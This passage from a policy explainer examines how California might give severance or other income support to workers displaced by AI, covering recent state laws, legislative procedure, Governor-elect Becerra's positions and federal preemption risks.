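Fisher Phillips suggested that employers might be able to use the timetable to argue for delaying SB 951, the bill on notice of AI layoffs. Newsom had asked the Labor Agency to recommend changes to Cal-WARN, and SB 951 would change that law before the recommendations arrived. Legislators passed the bill anyway, and Newsom signed it 48 days before the recommendations were due.

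Employers could use the same argument against a severance bill in 2027. That argument would be reasonable if the state published the review, because legislators could then see what the agency had learned about costs and other countries. Otherwise, employers would be asking legislators to wait for a document they might never see.

The firm also pointed out that California almost certainly cannot make private employers bargain with unions over AI, because federal law governs private-sector bargaining. The state could instead find out what unions have already won, such as minimum severance or a promise of retraining, and require every employer to provide it. The Supreme Court accepted a law of this kind in *Fort Halifax*, holding that federal bargaining law did not override Maine's severance statute either, because a state may set minimum standards for union and non-union workers alike. The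 October review of bargaining could therefore matter even to the support analyst, who has no union.

In an interview for ABC7 News' *CA eyes AI regulation as Newsom orders new workforce protections* (2026), Stanford law professor Nate Persily called the order admirable and important. He said "the jury is still out" on whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, and warned that laws on AI seem to go out of date within two months. His warning applies to laws that have to define AI or list the jobs it threatens, but not to a rule granting a week's wages per year of service after any mass layoff, because that rule doesn't refer to any technology.

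### The laws Newsom signed in September

None of the workplace AI laws that Newsom signed in September provides severance, income support or company stock. They limit the use of AI to discipline or fire workers, ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, prohibit employers from predicting workers' emotional states, and leave decisions about patient care to health professionals. SB 951 adds information to layoff notices. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes other new laws that prevent AI from replacing California State University faculty and require public-school employees to be human. These laws may save some jobs, but they don't provide payments to displaced workers.

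No law in the package creates a safety net for workers who are replaced, although Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a group that backed the bills, told Merchant that they ensure workers cannot be "replaced without a safety net". The closest thing to financial support is a tax credit for local newsrooms, worth $20,000 a year for each of the first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. A newsroom with eight reporters could claim $145,000 a year and would lose $15,000 of that if it replaced one of them with software. This gives the newsroom a reason to keep the reporter, but a reporter who is dismissed gets none of the money.

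Unions had told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support for a presidential campaign. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), they co-sponsored nine AI bills that reached him, but the new laws he announced on 30 September did not include several that they wanted. Gonzalez said he was "catching up with the overwhelming sentiment of the American people" and that the law on firing workers with AI should have been stronger. As passed, it no longer covered contractors or let workers appeal, and workers could not sue to make an employer comply.

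Merchant reports that Newsom vetoed several bills, including one that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. That bill would have given public employees some of the influence that Walls had asked for in May.

Speaking of the new laws, Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant that unions had put "the first big stake in the ground" but that much remained to be done. Most of those laws protect people while they still have a job.

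### How a recommendation becomes law

Even if the Labor Agency recommended compulsory severance, a legislator would have to introduce a bill. The last session ended in August, and bills that failed in it do not carry over to the new Legislature, which first meets on 7 December 2026. A severance bill would go through committees on labour and on spending, then a full vote, in one house and then the other. An ordinary bill needs 41 of the 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of the 40 in the Senate. For comparison, SB 951 first passed the Senate by 28 votes to 9, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

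The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Legislators can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, but they have not done so for more than forty years. A bill introduced in January 2027 would probably reach the governor that autumn and take effect on 1 January 2028. That would be too late for the analyst if she lost her job in March 2027, unless legislators passed the bill as an urgency measure, which also requires two-thirds of each house.

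| Idea | Who would have to act | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity for Work Sharing | EDD | None |
| More subsidised jobs under existing rules | Legislature and governor, through the budget | Majority |
| Minimum severance from private employers | Legislature and governor | Majority |
| Early vesting or new shares for laid-off workers | Legislature and governor | Majority |
| A higher payroll tax to pay for larger unemployment benefits | Legislature and governor | Two-thirds |
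| A state purchase of shares in AI companies | Legislature, then probably voters | Two-thirds, then a majority of voters |

A minimum severance law would need fewer votes than a higher payroll tax because the employer pays the worker directly. California's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house for any law that makes a taxpayer pay more state tax. The Legislative Analyst's Office's plan to tax the first $46,800 of each worker's pay would need that two-thirds vote. A bill to raise the $450 weekly benefit without new money would need only a majority, but it would push the unemployment fund further into debt. A stock mandate could pass with as few votes as severance but could still fail in court, partly because California has limited power over Delaware companies.

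Funding is the main requirement for subsidised jobs. The governor must propose a budget by 10 January, and the Legislature must pass one by 15 June with a simple majority. At the state minimum wage, $10 million would cover the wages for about 570 six-month full-time jobs, excluding staff and training costs. Opening the jobs to people like the analyst, who receives no public aid, would probably also require a separate bill to change the eligibility rules. Legislators can pass such a bill alongside the budget, also by a majority.

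State agencies can do much less on their own. EDD can advertise Work Sharing, simplify its forms and improve the tracker, but it cannot raise the benefit or drop a condition set by statute. Agencies can issue regulations only to carry out powers that a statute gives them, and no statute lets the Labor Agency require private companies to pay severance. The state has more freedom as an employer. It could negotiate severance for its own staff with unions such as SEIU Local 1000, although legislators would have to approve the money.

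Newsom could also call the Legislature into a special session before he leaves office. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that in September he left open the possibility of one on AI. In November AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, suggested a special session for the new safety recommendations, according to Newsroom America. Legislators in a special session can pass laws only on the subjects the governor has listed, so they could not add severance if Newsom listed only AI safety.

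Supporters could also avoid the Legislature by collecting signatures to put a severance law to voters. The next regular election for such a measure is in November 2028.

### What Xavier Becerra has said

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former US health secretary, won the election for governor on 3 November 2026 and takes office on 4 January. Kuang (2026), in *It's official*, expected him to keep most of Newsom's policies but to make fewer large promises.

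The order has no expiry date. California governors' executive orders generally stay in force until a governor withdraws or replaces them, so this one should survive Newsom's departure. But Becerra can cancel it with a signature, and he will choose the people who run the agencies. EDD's reports on businesses' hiring are the assignment most at risk if he changes course, because they continue until the end of 2027. He will have the safety-net review if the agency has finished it, but he has no duty to act on it or publish it.

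*Artificial Intelligence*, a policy page from Becerra's campaign, mentions neither severance nor company stock. It promises to track the jobs that AI displaces and to build training programmes for people who change occupation. The page says that "displacement without support is abandonment", but the support it describes is mostly training, which does not replace lost wages. It also says the government must be ready to adjust taxes and spending if AI transforms the economy quickly, which leaves room for further support. Becerra came closer to SEIU Local 1000's position than Newsom had by promising state employees a voice before the state deploys AI that affects their jobs.

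Becerra also raised the idea of public ownership at an event before the election, saying "We could buy some equity in AI to make sure that we all gain" (CalMatters, 2026). When reporters asked him about it afterwards, he denied supporting such a policy outright, and said only that something like it "wouldn't be totally far-fetched".

A state fund that held company stock for all residents would be legally difficult to create. California's constitution bars the Legislature from authorising the state to become a stockholder in a corporation. Public pension funds have an exception, which is how CalPERS can own shares. A fund for all residents would probably need one too, and amending the constitution takes a two-thirds vote in each house and a statewide vote. The state might avoid an amendment by holding the shares in trust for individual residents, but a court would have to accept that the state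 was not the owner.

As a new member of Congress in 1993, Becerra campaigned against the North American Free Trade Agreement but voted for it after supporters added labour protections and a lending programme. American jobs went abroad anyway, and he told CalMatters that he learned not to back anything until he was sure of it. As governor, he may want strong evidence that a support programme works before he signs it, and he may be wary of offering workers help that turns out to be too small.

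Severance will compete with other problems for Becerra's attention. CalMatters' *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor* (2026) listed wildfire costs and healthcare cuts among the problems he will face immediately, and CBS News' *Becerra prepares to take office as California governor, with budget challenges looming* (2026) described a difficult start for the state's finances. He must present his first budget within six days of taking office. These pressures favour ideas that cost the state little, such as employer-paid severance, over larger unemployment benefits. The only AI legislation he has firmly promised to pursue quickly concerns the safety recommendations.

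### Federal efforts against state AI laws

President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. CalMatters' *Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* explains that the order directs the Justice Department and two regulators to challenge state AI laws. It also calls for model legislation that Congress could pass to override those laws, with exceptions for subjects such as children's safety and state governments' own use of AI. Federal agencies must explore withholding grants from states that keep regulating AI. California had up to $1.8 billion in broadband funding at risk.

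Neither Trump nor Newsom can repeal or amend a California law by executive order. The federal government can block one only if the Justice Department persuades a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or if Congress passes a statute that overrides it. Two attempts to get such a statute through Congress failed in 2025.

A severance law that covered every mass layoff would be a poor target for a federal challenge. Like the minimum wage, it would regulate what employers owe workers, and the amount would be the same whether the layoffs resulted from AI or from lost business. The California laws that CalMatters thought federal agencies might challenge deal with matters such as price-setting algorithms and AI training data, and none concerns severance or unemployment benefits.

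A severance requirement that covered only AI layoffs would be easier to attack. The analyst's employer would owe her severance if it replaced her with software, but not if it moved her job to Texas. Federal lawyers could describe that as a charge on using AI. Whether a future federal statute blocked the requirement would depend on how Congress defined a law regulating AI. SB 951 is open to a similar attack because it makes employers disclose more when AI causes a layoff.

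Older federal laws are a more immediate constraint. ERISA could override a badly drafted severance law whatever Trump does. Unemployment insurance is also subject to federal standards, and employers receive a federal tax credit of up to $378 a year per worker only if their state's system meets them. If California paid for wage insurance out of its unemployment fund in breach of those standards, its employers could lose the credit.
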